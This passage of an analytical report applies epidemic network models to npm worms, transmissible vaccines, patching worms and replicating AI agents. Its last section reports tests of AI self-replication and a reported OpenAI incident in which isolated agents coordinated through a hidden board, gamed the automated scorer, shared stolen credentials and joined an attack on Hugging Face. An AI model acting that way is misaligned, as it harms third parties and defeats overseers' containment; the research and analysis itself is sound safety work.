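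| 19 May 2026 | One maintainer's account | 323 in about an hour |
| 1 June 2026 | A Red Hat employee's GitHub account | At least 32 |
| 4 August 2026 | The maintainer of keyv, a data-storage package | More than 400 |

Package counts exaggerate how often a worm passed from one account to another. Of the 169 packages infected on 11 May, 70 per cent belonged to three groups: 42 to TanStack, 57 to the software company UiPath and 19 to a collection of aviation data. On 19 May the 323 packages came from a single compromised account. That attack shows how much one account can control, but estimating R0 would require knowing which account infected which.

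The counts for August also differ. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reports that the security company SafeDep had verified infected versions of 79 packages, and that nobody could reproduce the larger totals from a complete public list at the time. It gives another company's count as at least 868 packages, while IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* (2026) gives the same company's count as 444. Both articles report 1,381 infected versions.

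The starting point in August was certainly a hub. Elastic Security Labs put the previous month's downloads at over 600 million for keyv alone and over 1.3 billion for all the maintainer's affected packages. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of people exposed was much smaller. According to OSV, an open database of software vulnerabilities, the worm spread widely because one maintainer controlled two families of packages.

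A self-spreading attack can also begin without a hub. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 packages, published by two accounts, whose names imitated those of popular tools. The attack depended on developers choosing the wrong package. Protecting well-known maintainers would not have prevented the first infections, though it could have stopped the worm from using their accounts later.

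### Defences at the registry

One of the recent defences GitHub describes in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026) is an almost textbook case of targeted immunization. Since June 2026, an account with a large influence on npm cannot publish for 72 hours after someone changes its e-mail address or logs in with a recovery code. This gives the real owner time to recover a stolen account.

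The lock protects hubs only against attacks that change the e-mail address, not against a worm that steals a valid publishing credential. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, published after the 2025 worm, GitHub promised stricter authentication and wider use of trusted publishing, which lets an automated build system publish packages without a long-lived credential that a worm could steal. But the attack of 11 May 2026 began by hijacking TanStack's own build system, so it needed no stolen credential.

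Other measures apply to accounts of any size. Maintainers can now require a second approval before npm releases a new version. The next major version of the npm program stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows it, which removes the route that most of these worms used. GitHub's automatic update service waits three days before proposing a new release, except for security fixes. Like the standstill for British livestock, this delay gives others time to notice an infection before it spreads further.

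Developers can also pin the exact versions of the packages they use, as CISA recommended. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that pinning delays fixes too, and found that up to 40 per cent of packages already relied on code with known vulnerabilities.

GitHub does not mention limiting how many packages an npm account can publish per hour, which would be a form of throttling. The account compromised on 19 May published 639 versions in about an hour, far more than a person normally would. A limit of ten packages an hour would have left most of the account's packages uninfected, though it would help less if the worm started with the most popular ones.

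npm itself can also act as a filter, since every infected package has to pass through it. GitHub reports that npm scans all of the more than 30,000 packages published each day, and that a person checks each suspected case before npm acts. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1 per cent of packages, it would hold up about 300 legitimate releases a day. But four releases containing a known version of the worm got past the scanner in September 2026, according to Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026).

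### Filtering at Internet providers

A large Internet provider is in a similar position to npm. It forwards a worm's traffic without becoming infected, so it is not a node in the worm's network. But a few large providers carry a great deal of traffic, so filters there could block many routes between infected and vulnerable computers. *Internet Quarantine* (2003), by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, examined the requirements for containing worms, and Balthrop and colleagues cite it among the proposals of the time.

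If filters block a share c of a random-scanning worm's probes, R0 falls to R0(1 − c). Filters that cover 90 per cent of routes would reduce Code Red's R0 from 43 to 4.3. They would have to cover 98 per cent to stop it without other measures. The worm also spreads while providers are recognizing it and agreeing on what to block. In the calculation for Code Red, one infected server leads to about 230 after three hours and 46,000 after six.

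Traffic can also determine the threshold directly. Meloni, Arenas and Moreno (2009), in *Traffic-driven Epidemic Spreading in Finite-size Scale-Free Networks*, modelled an infection that can cross a link only when a packet of data does. Each of N nodes creates r packets per time step on average, with random destinations. If b is the share of all routes that pass through a node, the infection persists when its chance of transmission per packet exceeds

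βc = ⟨b⟩/(⟨b²⟩ × rN)

The ratio has the same form as ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, but with the traffic through a node in place of its number of links. Doubling the traffic halves the threshold, so even a finite network can have a threshold close to zero if it carries enough traffic. Simulations agreed with the formula. When nodes could forward only a limited number of packets, the network became congested, and prevalence stopped rising even when the nodes created more packets.

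In this model, nodes that forward packets can become infected themselves. This assumption fits air travel, Meloni and colleagues' comparison, better than it fits worms, because a router normally passes a worm's probe along without running it. Congestion still matters for worms, because Balthrop and colleagues note that the extra traffic is often the main symptom of an attack. Congestion that slows the worm therefore also disrupts other users of the network.

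### What each defence changes

In the mean-field theory for two-way links, R0 = (β/μ) × ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. Throttling and filtering lower the transmission rate β. Cleaning infected computers faster raises the removal rate μ. Patching in advance reduces the share of nodes that can catch the infection, and protecting hubs reduces the second moment ⟨k²⟩.

The table applies these measures to Code Red, assuming each server takes a day to clean, and to the earlier skewed network of 1,000 nodes, where 20 nodes have 70 links each and λ is 0.1.

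| Measure | R0 for Code Red | R0 in the skewed network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 2.4 |
| Cut the transmission rate to a sixth | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Clean infected nodes 24 times as fast | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Patch half of the nodes at random | 22 | 1.2 |
| Protect the best-connected 1.7% | 43 | Just under 1 |

Protecting 17 nodes stops the infection in the skewed network, but protecting 1.7 per cent of the servers has almost no effect on Code Red. The other measures lower R0 by the same factor in both cases, so they are safer choices when nobody knows which network the next worm will use. Combining a limit of one probe a second with filters on 90 per cent of routes would lower Code Red's R0 to about 0.7, although neither would be enough alone.

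GitHub now lets companies revoke all of a user's credentials at once, which shortens the time a stolen account stays infectious. But Unit 42 warns that one npm worm in May 2026 deleted a victim's files if it detected that its stolen credential no longer worked, so the victim had to remove the worm before revoking the credential.

Segmentation, which divides a network into parts with few connections between them, may not lower R0 within a segment, but it can limit how many segments a worm reaches. Suppose each segment has 1,000 computers and a worm that enters a segment infects all of them. If each infected computer has a 1 in 2,000 chance of infecting another segment, each infected segment infects 0.5 more on average, and the outbreak reaches about two segments in total. If the chance is 1 in 500, each infected segment infects two more on average, and the worm can spread through the whole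 network. An administrator account that works in every segment could easily raise the chance by that much.

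## Countermeasures that spread by themselves, 1999 to 2026

Patching computers and vaccinating animals both require someone to reach the nodes that need protection, and targeting hubs also requires finding them. A protective agent that copies itself could make both tasks unnecessary. If it travels along the same links as the infection, it too reaches well-connected nodes more often than others.

In the skewed network of 1,000 nodes, where 20 hubs have 70 links each, an ordinary vaccine given to a random node protects one of those hubs 2 per cent of the time, while a vaccine that crosses a random link reaches one 23 per cent of the time. Suppose that a node that catches the vaccine through a link passes it to 0.5 others on average. The first recipient, chosen at random, has fewer links on average and passes it to only 0.13 others, but each of these starts a chain that averages two nodes. One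 dose therefore protects an average of 0.26 extra nodes and raises the average number of 70-link hubs protected from 0.02 to 0.08. If each node that catches the vaccine passes it to 0.8 others instead of 0.5, one dose protects an average of 0.26 of these hubs, slightly more than the 0.23 from giving an ordinary vaccine to a named contact. These figures apply to the first few doses, before the chains reach hubs that are already immune.

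The vaccine must also be able to spread through the contacts that transmit the disease. According to *Design of field trials for the evaluation of transmissible vaccines*, a vaccine may fail to spread where contacts are sparse.

### How much a weak vaccine saves

Nuismer, Althouse and colleagues (2016), in *Eradicating infectious disease using weakly transmissible vaccines*, recommend vaccines that spread only a little, because a highly transmissible one has more scope to evolve back into a harmful form. If each vaccinated host passes the vaccine to R others and R is below 1, a dose in a well-mixed population protects

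1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

hosts, which is two at R = 0.5 and five at R = 0.8. Every chain ends by itself, so the vaccine disappears after the programme stops.

A dose protects fewer hosts as immunity builds up, because a vaccinated animal passes the vaccine to only R(1 − φ) others when a share φ of the animals is already immune. Basinski, Nuismer and Remien (2019), in *A little goes a long way*, applied this to rabies campaigns that drop vaccine in baits. When a campaign keeps immunity steady, R(1 − φ) is the share of newly immune animals that caught the vaccine from another animal, so the campaign can cut its baits by that share. The table counts only doses that reach a susceptible animal.

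| R | Hosts protected per dose at the start | Hosts protected per dose when half are immune | Baits saved when half are immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 45% |

American campaigns from 2006 to 2010 used about 2 million baits a year for grey foxes and coyotes. Basinski and colleagues calculate that a vaccine with an R of 0.9 would have reduced the number of baits needed by 28 per cent for foxes and 40 per cent for coyotes. The reduction is smaller for foxes because the campaigns had already made 69 per cent of them immune, compared with 55 per cent of coyotes. The total saving would have been $1.4 million of the $4.4 million spent on baits each year, if the new baits cost no more than the old ones.

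Raccoons are harder to protect. Campaigns immunised only 29 to 37 per cent of them, against a target of 50 per cent. A transmissible vaccine with an R between 0.85 and 1.18 would close that gap if the baits were evenly spread, but aircraft drop them along flight lines. Where raccoons range over only about a square kilometre and baits land close to the lines, a vaccine that stays infectious for a month needs an R of about 2 in the model, because weak transmission immunises more raccoons near the baits but does not carry the vaccine far.

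A transmissible vaccine can also protect a population faster than an ordinary one. Nuismer, May and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling epidemics with transmissible vaccines*, calculate that a vaccine with an R of 0.9 would take 58 per cent as long as an ordinary vaccine to protect a population against influenza, and 39 per cent as long against smallpox. But if vaccination starts only when the epidemic does, the benefit depends heavily on how contagious the disease is. For influenza, with an R0 of 2, the share of people infected falls from 58 per cent with an ordinary vaccine to 31 per cent with the transmissible one. For smallpox, with an R0 of 6, it falls only from 96 to 94 per cent.

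### A trial on a Spanish island

In 1999 Spanish researchers tested a self-spreading vaccine on a small island off Menorca that had about 300 wild rabbits. The vaccine was a mild strain of the myxoma virus, modified to protect against both myxomatosis and rabbit haemorrhagic disease. The two diseases and hunting have depleted Europe's wild rabbits, which are prey for at least 29 species. *The current status and future directions of myxoma virus* explains that the commercial vaccines are unsuitable in the wild because someone has to give them to each rabbit individually.

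The researchers injected 76 rabbits. About half of the others then developed antibodies, or roughly 1.5 extra rabbits per injection. The researchers saw no harmful effects. The formula 1/(1 − R) would put R at 0.6, but it ignores the decline in susceptible rabbits on the island. In the SIR model, R is the logarithm of the factor by which the susceptible group shrank, divided by the share of all rabbits that received or caught the vaccine. That gives ln 2/0.63, or 1.1. Because this R is so close to 1, the trial left it unclear whether the vaccine would die out or persist in a larger population.

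### Lassa virus in mice

Lassa virus sickens tens of thousands of people a year in West Africa, nearly all of whom catch it from the urine or faeces of a single species of mouse. The mice live so briefly that it would be hard to vaccinate newborns fast enough with baits, so researchers want a vaccine that persists in the mouse population.

A vaccine with an R above 1 can keep circulating without further doses. In the standard model, the share of animals it reaches settles at 1 − 1/R, and the disease stops spreading once more than 1 − 1/R0 of them are immune. The vaccine can therefore stop the disease on its own only if its R is higher than the disease's R0.

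In *Evaluating vectors for the design of a spillover-disrupting Lassa virus transmissible vaccine*, Nuismer, Remien and colleagues (2026) looked for a suitable vaccine carrier among the viruses these mice already have. They tested 241 mice from in and around a town in northern Sierra Leone and found two common cytomegaloviruses, herpesviruses that usually infect only one species. They estimated R0 at 2.99 for the first and 1.96 for the second, compared with 1.54 to 1.74 for Lassa virus in nearby Guinea. Only the first exceeds Lassa virus by a comfortable margin, because the plausible range for the second starts at 1.58.

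In simulations that vaccinated 1 per cent of the mice, a vaccine based on the first virus reached half the population within a year, and one based on the second reached 12 per cent. These are best cases because they assume that no mouse already carries the virus, whereas 72 per cent of mice in the field carried the first one. If the wild virus blocks the vaccine, someone has to keep adding doses. Even then, the vaccine covered about three times as many mice as an ordinary vaccine given at the same rate, if modifying the virus reduced its spread by only 5 per cent.

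Many mice carried both viruses, so neither seems to prevent infection with the other. This does not show that a vaccine could infect a mouse already carrying the virus it was made from. It is also unknown whether the first virus can provoke strong immunity to Lassa and still spread well. Nuismer and Remien's team rules out releasing prototypes to find out, which leaves laboratory experiments. *Molecular cloning and host range analysis of three cytomegaloviruses from Mastomys natalensis*, a 2025 laboratory study, examined how well the mouse viruses grow in different types of cell.

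A similar project targets rabies in vampire bats. *One step closer to a transmissible vaccine for rabies virus* (Nuismer, 2022) describes a bat herpesvirus that could carry a vaccine in Peru. An earlier estimate put the virus's R0 at 6.9, but Nuismer and Remien's team suspects that the estimate combined several similar viruses.

### Objections and replies

In January 2022 Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and several colleagues criticized this research in the journal *Science*. According to AAAS's *Is risky research eroding norms over release of self-spreading viruses?*, they argued that virologists had long considered modified self-spreading viruses too unpredictable to use outside contained facilities, and that this norm was eroding.

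Their main scientific objection is mutation. Gizmodo quotes them as calling such vaccines "genetically too unstable to be used safely and predictably outside contained facilities". There is a precedent in the oral polio vaccine, whose weakened virus has sometimes regained its virulence. Developers reply that this risk comes from weakening a dangerous virus, and that a harmless carrier stays harmless if it loses the part that protects against Lassa. Nuismer and May's team treats that loss as an engineering problem, because the carrier alone then competes with the vaccine. *Fine-tuning the evolutionary stability of recombinant herpesviral transmissible vaccines* (Chan, Nuismer and colleagues, 2024) examines how to control it.

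The reply is reasonable for the Lassa project, but it does not apply to the rabbit vaccine, which was a strain of a rabbit pathogen. It also does not rule out other changes in a virus that circulates for years.

Lentzos and her colleagues also warned of irreversible consequences, according to King's College London's *Greater controls are needed to tackle potential risks from lab-made 'self-spreading' viruses* (2022). A vaccine with an R below 1 largely avoids this risk, as long as evolution does not raise its R. The Lassa candidates have an R well above 1, so they would need some other way to die out. *Evolution and containment of transmissible recombinant vector vaccines* finds that only a narrow range of transmission and mutation rates would let a vaccine eradicate a disease and then die out.

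In *Recombinant transmissible vaccines will be intrinsically contained despite the ability to superinfect*, Bull, Nuismer and colleagues expect competition from the wild carrier virus to limit the spread of such vaccines. That is reassuring about safety, but it would also limit how many animals the vaccines protect. Nautilus describes a more cautious option, a vaccine paste applied to a bat's fur. Other bats swallow the paste when they groom the treated bat, and the vaccine spreads no further.

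Consent is harder to settle, because infected animals cross borders. A country that approves a release may in effect decide for its neighbours. Guy Reeves, one of Lentzos's co-authors, argued that developers and funders should first address needs in their own countries, where their fellow citizens can debate the plans, instead of proposing field tests in equatorial ones. In *Developing transmissible vaccines for animal infections*, Streicker, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) answered with commitments that include developing vaccines together with the people affected, and also proposed checkpoints between stages of development and partnerships with international governance. These commitments are sensible but voluntary, and they would not give a neighbouring country a veto.

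The critics also worry about misuse, because knowing how to make a modified virus spread reliably could help someone release a harmful one. Choosing carriers that infect a single species makes accidents less likely, but does little to prevent misuse of knowledge that applies to other viruses. Whether the research is worth that risk depends on the alternatives, and Nuismer and Bull consider the current approach to diseases that jump from animals to people ineffective. Lentzos finds it far from clear that the benefits would outweigh the risks. No field result for Lassa or rabies yet supports either side.

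### Worms that patch computers

Programmers had the same idea. On 1 September 2001, six weeks after the main outbreak of the Code Red worm, someone posted Code Green, a program meant to repair infected servers, to a security mailing list. LinuxSecurity reports that Code Green's author refused responsibility for any damage, and that a second programmer posted a similar program, CRclean, which he had deliberately broken.

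When the Nimda worm appeared on 18 September, some administrators wondered whether it was Code Green. One of them, signing as richard (2001), wrote in *Code Green???* that the worm had infected machines he had already patched against Code Red. Administrators have to treat unknown software spreading through a network as hostile, whatever its author intended.

Two years later someone released a worm meant to patch computers without their owners' permission. Blaster, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared on 11 August 2003, and infections peaked two days later. On 18 August Naraine (2003), in *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*, reported a new worm called Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and then tried to install Microsoft's patch. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, called Welchia a misguided attempt to do good. The worm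 also used a second, older flaw and made computers unstable.

Welchia's search for new computers caused more trouble. ITWeb carried a warning from the security company Symantec that the worm was swamping the internal networks of large companies and preventing staff from cleaning up after Blaster. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* listed random restarts among the symptoms. Microsoft found that the worm installed the patch improperly, so even the repair was unreliable. The worm was reportedly due to delete itself on 1 January 2004, more than four months after its release.

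### Why a late start loses the race

Even a flawless patching worm would have had a timing problem. Suppose it starts from one machine D hours after the harmful worm did, and both search equally fast. The patching worm can take over both infected and uninfected machines, and it makes them immune to the harmful worm. Its growth curve is then the same as the harmful worm's would have been alone, but D hours later.

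An untouched machine falls to whichever worm finds it first. The number of machines running either worm therefore follows the harmful worm's original curve, and the number still infected is the difference between the two curves. If a is the growth rate, the largest share of machines infected at one time is

tanh(aD/4)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1. Code Red's early growth rate was about 1.8 per hour.

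| Head start of the harmful worm | Largest share infected at one time |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22% |
| 1 hour | 42% |
| 3 hours | 87% |
| 6 hours | 99% |

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to Internet attacks, reported that Code Red infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours. The patching worm Code Green appeared 44 days later. Releasing such a worm from 1,000 machines at once would make up for just under four hours of delay.

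The patching worm does not reduce the traffic either. In this model, at every moment as many machines are searching for new victims as if nobody had intervened, and the number stays high after the harmful worm has gone. Real traffic could be heavier, because each repaired machine also has to download a patch. A patching worm could eliminate the harmful worm sooner by searching faster, but that would add still more traffic, and congestion would slow the repairs. Manual patching was already difficult during the outbreak. According to CAIDA, Code Red was sending so many probes on 19 July 2001 that it infected many machines while they were being patched.

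A countermeasure's ability to reach hubs automatically doesn't help against a worm that tries random addresses, because such a worm spreads without hubs. Automatic updates before the outbreak would have been a better defense against Blaster. The flaw it used had been public for 26 days when the worm appeared, and updates installed during that time would have protected computers without having to outpace the worm.

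A vaccine that cannot cure infected hosts does even worse when it starts after the infection. If it spreads as fast as the infection and both compete for the same susceptible hosts, the ratio of vaccinated to infected hosts stays constant. At Code Red's growth rate, a vaccine released three hours late would protect fewer than one host for every 200 infected. Lassa virus is different because it is already established and most mice die young. Each generation of newborn mice gives a vaccine another chance, so it does not need to spread faster than an epidemic.

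### Vigilante software on home devices

Home routers and cameras seem a better target for patching worms, since many owners never update them. In 2015 security researchers described Wifatch, software that had spread to tens of thousands of such devices. It removed malicious programs and left messages telling owners to change their passwords. Hajime followed in 2016 and competed with Mirai, a worm that used cameras and routers to overload websites. Hajime closed some of the routes Mirai used and displayed a note whose author claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. By one estimate it was on about 300,000 devices by April 2017.

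Hajime protected a device only until it restarted, after which the first worm to find the device took it over. If both worms search equally fast, Hajime needs three times as many devices as Mirai to reach three quarters of restarted devices first, and 99 times as many to reach 99 per cent first. It would have to keep searching indefinitely, and the owners would have to trust an anonymous author who could later use the devices for something else.

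BrickerBot went further in 2017 by permanently disabling insecure devices. Its creator claimed to have disabled more than 10 million, but nobody has verified that figure. A disabled camera can no longer be used in attacks, but its owner, who may not have known about the flaw, has to buy a new one.

### Clean-ups by court order

Governments have cleaned computers remotely without releasing anything that spreads. In the United States, the FBI asks a court for permission to send commands to infected machines it has identified. It often identifies them because the malware contacts a server that investigators or their partners control.

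| Target | What the FBI did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange mail servers, 2021 | Removed intruders' back doors from hundreds of servers | The flaw that had let the intruders in |
| Small office and home routers, 2023–24 | Removed software that Chinese state hackers used and blocked its return | A restart undid the block |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Deleted it from about 4,258 American computers | Infected USB drives could bring it back |

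PlugX is the closest comparison with Welchia, because this version had spread by itself on USB drives. French police and the security company Sekoia had developed a way to make it delete itself, and the FBI used this method under a series of warrants. The FBI needed only one command per computer, whereas a worm that searches at random would have needed about 12,000 probes to find each server vulnerable to Code Red. The FBI could also test the command beforehand, count the computers it reached and stop at any time.

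This method works only if someone can identify the infected machines and has a way to send them commands. A warrant also normally covers only one country, so the PlugX operation needed cooperation abroad. A court can authorize changes to a machine without its owner's consent, and in the Exchange operation the FBI tried to notify owners only after it had changed their servers. The FBI had been more cautious in 2011 with Coreflood, a program that stole passwords. A court let the FBI order infected computers to stop running the program, but the FBI deleted Coreflood only from computers whose owners had agreed in writing.

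## Replicating AI agents and the networks they would use, 2024 to 2026

The FBI could clean infected computers remotely because it could identify them and send them commands. An AI system that copied itself from machine to machine might not allow this, and several groups have tested how close AI systems are to being able to copy themselves this way. Others study how a plan or a habit passes from one AI agent to another without the AI itself being copied. An agent here is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps without a person approving each one.

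AI systems copy themselves over one network and spread behaviour over another. In the copying network, a node is a machine that can run the model or help to run it, and a link is a route for breaking into another machine. In the behaviour network, a node is an agent, and a link is anything through which it reads what another agent has written. A message board can therefore be the largest hub for spreading behaviour while playing no part in copying.

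### Tests of self-copying

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on new computers and remaining on those computers. Five leading models completed many of the separate tasks but posed no credible threat of replicating.

By May 2026 some models could complete the whole self-replication sequence in a controlled network set up by the research group Palisade. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports success rates above 80 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus models in some scenarios. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought even moderate monitoring in a real company could make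 the results far less alarming.

In June 2026 Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, described a prototype worm that uses a language model to choose its next steps. They ran it on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines, and it reached 20.4 of them on average in seven days. Gizmodo reported that it took about five days to infect half the machines. If it started from one machine, the number infected doubled about every 30 hours over those five days, whereas Code Red initially doubled every 23 minutes.

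Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported Anthropic's tests in October. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In a separate test on eight simplified nodes, the much larger GLM-5.2 completed a copying sequence on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the other. Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* that GLM-5.2, which takes up more than a terabyte, ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model on each node instead of copying itself.

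Anthropic has therefore not shown a small model copying itself across home devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even then, the hardware would severely limit them. Fifteen cheap television boxes running one model together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

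Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Geo News (2026) that running a small model on cheap televisions was no security crisis, and saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to study but warned against treating it as a prediction. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a worm that can improvise and needs no central service might be hard to contain.

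Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear eventually. But he told Engadget, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that Anthropic's test was "not full propagation" and that its break-in was trivial. He thinks AI will mainly make botnets (networks of hijacked devices) cheaper to build. The critics' case is strong as a description of what the tests showed but weaker as a forecast, since the models went from completing separate steps to completing simplified sequences in about a year.

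### What a copying system would depend on

In Zhou and Freeman's network test, every copy depended on the server that ran GLM-5.2, so switching off that server would have stopped the process on all eight nodes. They write that a replicator on home devices would have no central point to shut off. But Bailey expects a real AI botnet to install on each device a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, and whatever sends those instructions could be a hub.

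Public model repositories are another candidate. A replicator could carry its weights or download them from a repository. If it downloads them, the repository supplies the weights for every new copy without becoming infected, and could act as a filter, as npm does for software packages. But ordinary users download the same files, and blocking the download would not stop a replicator that carries its own weights. Moving the weights directly leaves other traces. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists transfers of several gigabytes to newly infected devices among the signs defenders could look for.

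If weaker machines relied on those with strong processors to run the model, a strong machine would be an attractive target and could also support many further infections. This combination of incoming and outgoing links lowers the threshold in a one-way network. Guan and colleagues' prototype runs its models on machines it has infected. Zhou and Freeman call data-centre processors a clear target, but The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that their experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. Strong machines may also matter less as more phones and laptops become able to run language models.

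Some agents could replicate without copying model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes, roughly 20 million times smaller than GLM-5.2. The files are easy to copy, but each copy needs access to a model running elsewhere. If the agents use stolen credentials to buy that access from a few commercial providers, those providers can cut off many copies at once. Providers would have less control if the agents could switch to a freely available model on unmonitored hardware.

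All of these hubs are plausible, but nobody has mapped the network of a spreading AI system or measured how much protecting a repository, a processor or a credential would slow it. The tests show dependence on particular machines and services, but not how unevenly links would be distributed outside the laboratory.

### Home devices with no hub to protect

If a worm searches for similar home devices and any device can infect any other, none of them is a hub, as with worms that try random addresses. The defence then depends on how long each device stays infected. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days. Their estimate is rough because it is based on one type of gadget and one earlier botnet, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026).

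If the number of infected devices would double every three days without intervention, each device causes (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23, new infections a day. R0 is then 0.23 times the number of days a device stays infected.

| Average time until someone cleans the device or cuts it off | R0 | Share of devices to protect in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.92 | None |
| 7 days | 1.6 | 38% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 86% |

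A worm this slow dies out if devices stay infected for less than about 4.3 days. At Code Red's early rate of 1.8 new infections an hour, each server could infect about 173 others in four days. Defenders therefore have more time to stop a slow worm, but only if they notice the infection, and few people check their television boxes for malware.

Splitting a model between devices adds another weakness. If a copy needs 15 devices and each has a 2 per cent chance of being unplugged on a given day, the copy has a 26 per cent chance of losing at least one that day. It would have to replace any it lost to keep running.

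Internet providers can shorten infections without knowing which devices matter most. Anthropic suggests that they notify customers and restrict infected connections to a short list of safe websites. Engadget reports that this worked well against the Mirai botnet. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on internet-connected devices. The ban protects new devices whatever their position in the network, but older ones remain in use.

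### When agents pass on a message

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of unsafe behaviour between agents as an epidemic in which one agent departs from its instructions, others read about its plan and adopt it, and some return to safe behaviour. The agents' weights do not change. An agent that would almost never invent a prohibited shortcut may still follow one that another agent presents as work in progress.

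In the simplest outbreak model, R is the number of agents that read an adopter's message multiplied by the chance that a reader adopts the plan and passes it on. The table uses an invented chance of 2 per cent. Its last column gives the share of messages that a filter would have to remove before any agent reads them to bring R down to 1.

| Readers per adopter | R | Share of messages to remove |
|---|---|---|
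| 10 | 0.2 | None |
| 50 | 1 | None |
| 100 | 2 | 50% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 96% |

On a shared board with ten readers, a chain reaches 1.25 agents on average, including the first, but the same weak message can start a large outbreak on a board with 1,200 readers. Every writer has as many contacts as the board has readers, so a large outbreak does not require any agent to be unusually well connected.

The model assumes that each message gives each reader an independent 2 per cent chance of adopting the plan. If so, an agent that has read messages from 100 adopters has an 87 per cent chance of having adopted it too. But the 2 per cent could also mean that one agent in fifty is easily persuaded and the rest are never persuaded. The first message would still recruit 24 agents, but the outbreak would stop there. An average success rate is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a test needs to expose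 the same agents repeatedly.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents took prohibited actions in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks and 40 to 95 per cent of the time when they inherited unsafe work already under way. At 40 per cent, three readers would be enough to push R above 1 if every recipient also passed the plan on. But the researchers placed the unsafe work in the agents' own records, which may be more persuasive than a message from a stranger, and they did not observe an outbreak passing through several agents.

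### The shared board at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that the agents communicated through an internal service meant for installing software. More than 50 found the main board within hours. About 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

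Many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. One agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the group, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. This made the credentials available to everyone who read the board.

The board was the clearest hub, but some agents also had more influence than others. One coordinator issued about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator, directly or through other agents. Even if the sample was random, the share in the whole group could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

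The 700 attackers made up 58 per cent of the 1,200 participants, but this is the share who had joined by the end, after reading an unknown number of messages, and not a rate of contagion. Some might have attacked anyway, since the agents faced similar tasks and may have reached similar ideas independently. Receiving an assignment is also different from adopting a plan one would otherwise have rejected. To estimate R, investigators would need to know what each agent read before it changed course, and ideally how similar agents behaved without access to the board.

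Wu and colleagues raise a similar doubt about how the agents found the board. One agent may have passed the board's location to another, but the agents may also have found it independently or through shared inputs. The board proves that the agents could communicate, and the traced assignments show influence along some of the links, but neither establishes that one rogue agent converted the rest.

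The investigation had limits. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that a small team spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the hacks, to search the records. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any.

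### Overturning a convention

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of hubs among agents. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, a co-author, helped develop the theory of the vanishing threshold in 2001. The team simulated a naming game in which two linked agents meet, each says one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings.

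Passaro and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents without running live language models. They used probabilities from earlier work, which had recorded how likely each of four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) was to choose each word after every possible set of memories. The simulations used 11 pairs of words, such as "tall" and "short".

To test how easily a convention could be overturned, they started 10,000 agents in agreement on one word, then committed some of them to saying only the other word, whatever they heard. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that converted the population in at least half of the runs. They compared a network with γ = 2.5, where agents had between 4 and 100 links, with one with γ = 5, where the number of links varied much less.

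The table gives the median critical shares. The columns for link ends are calculated here from the degree distributions.

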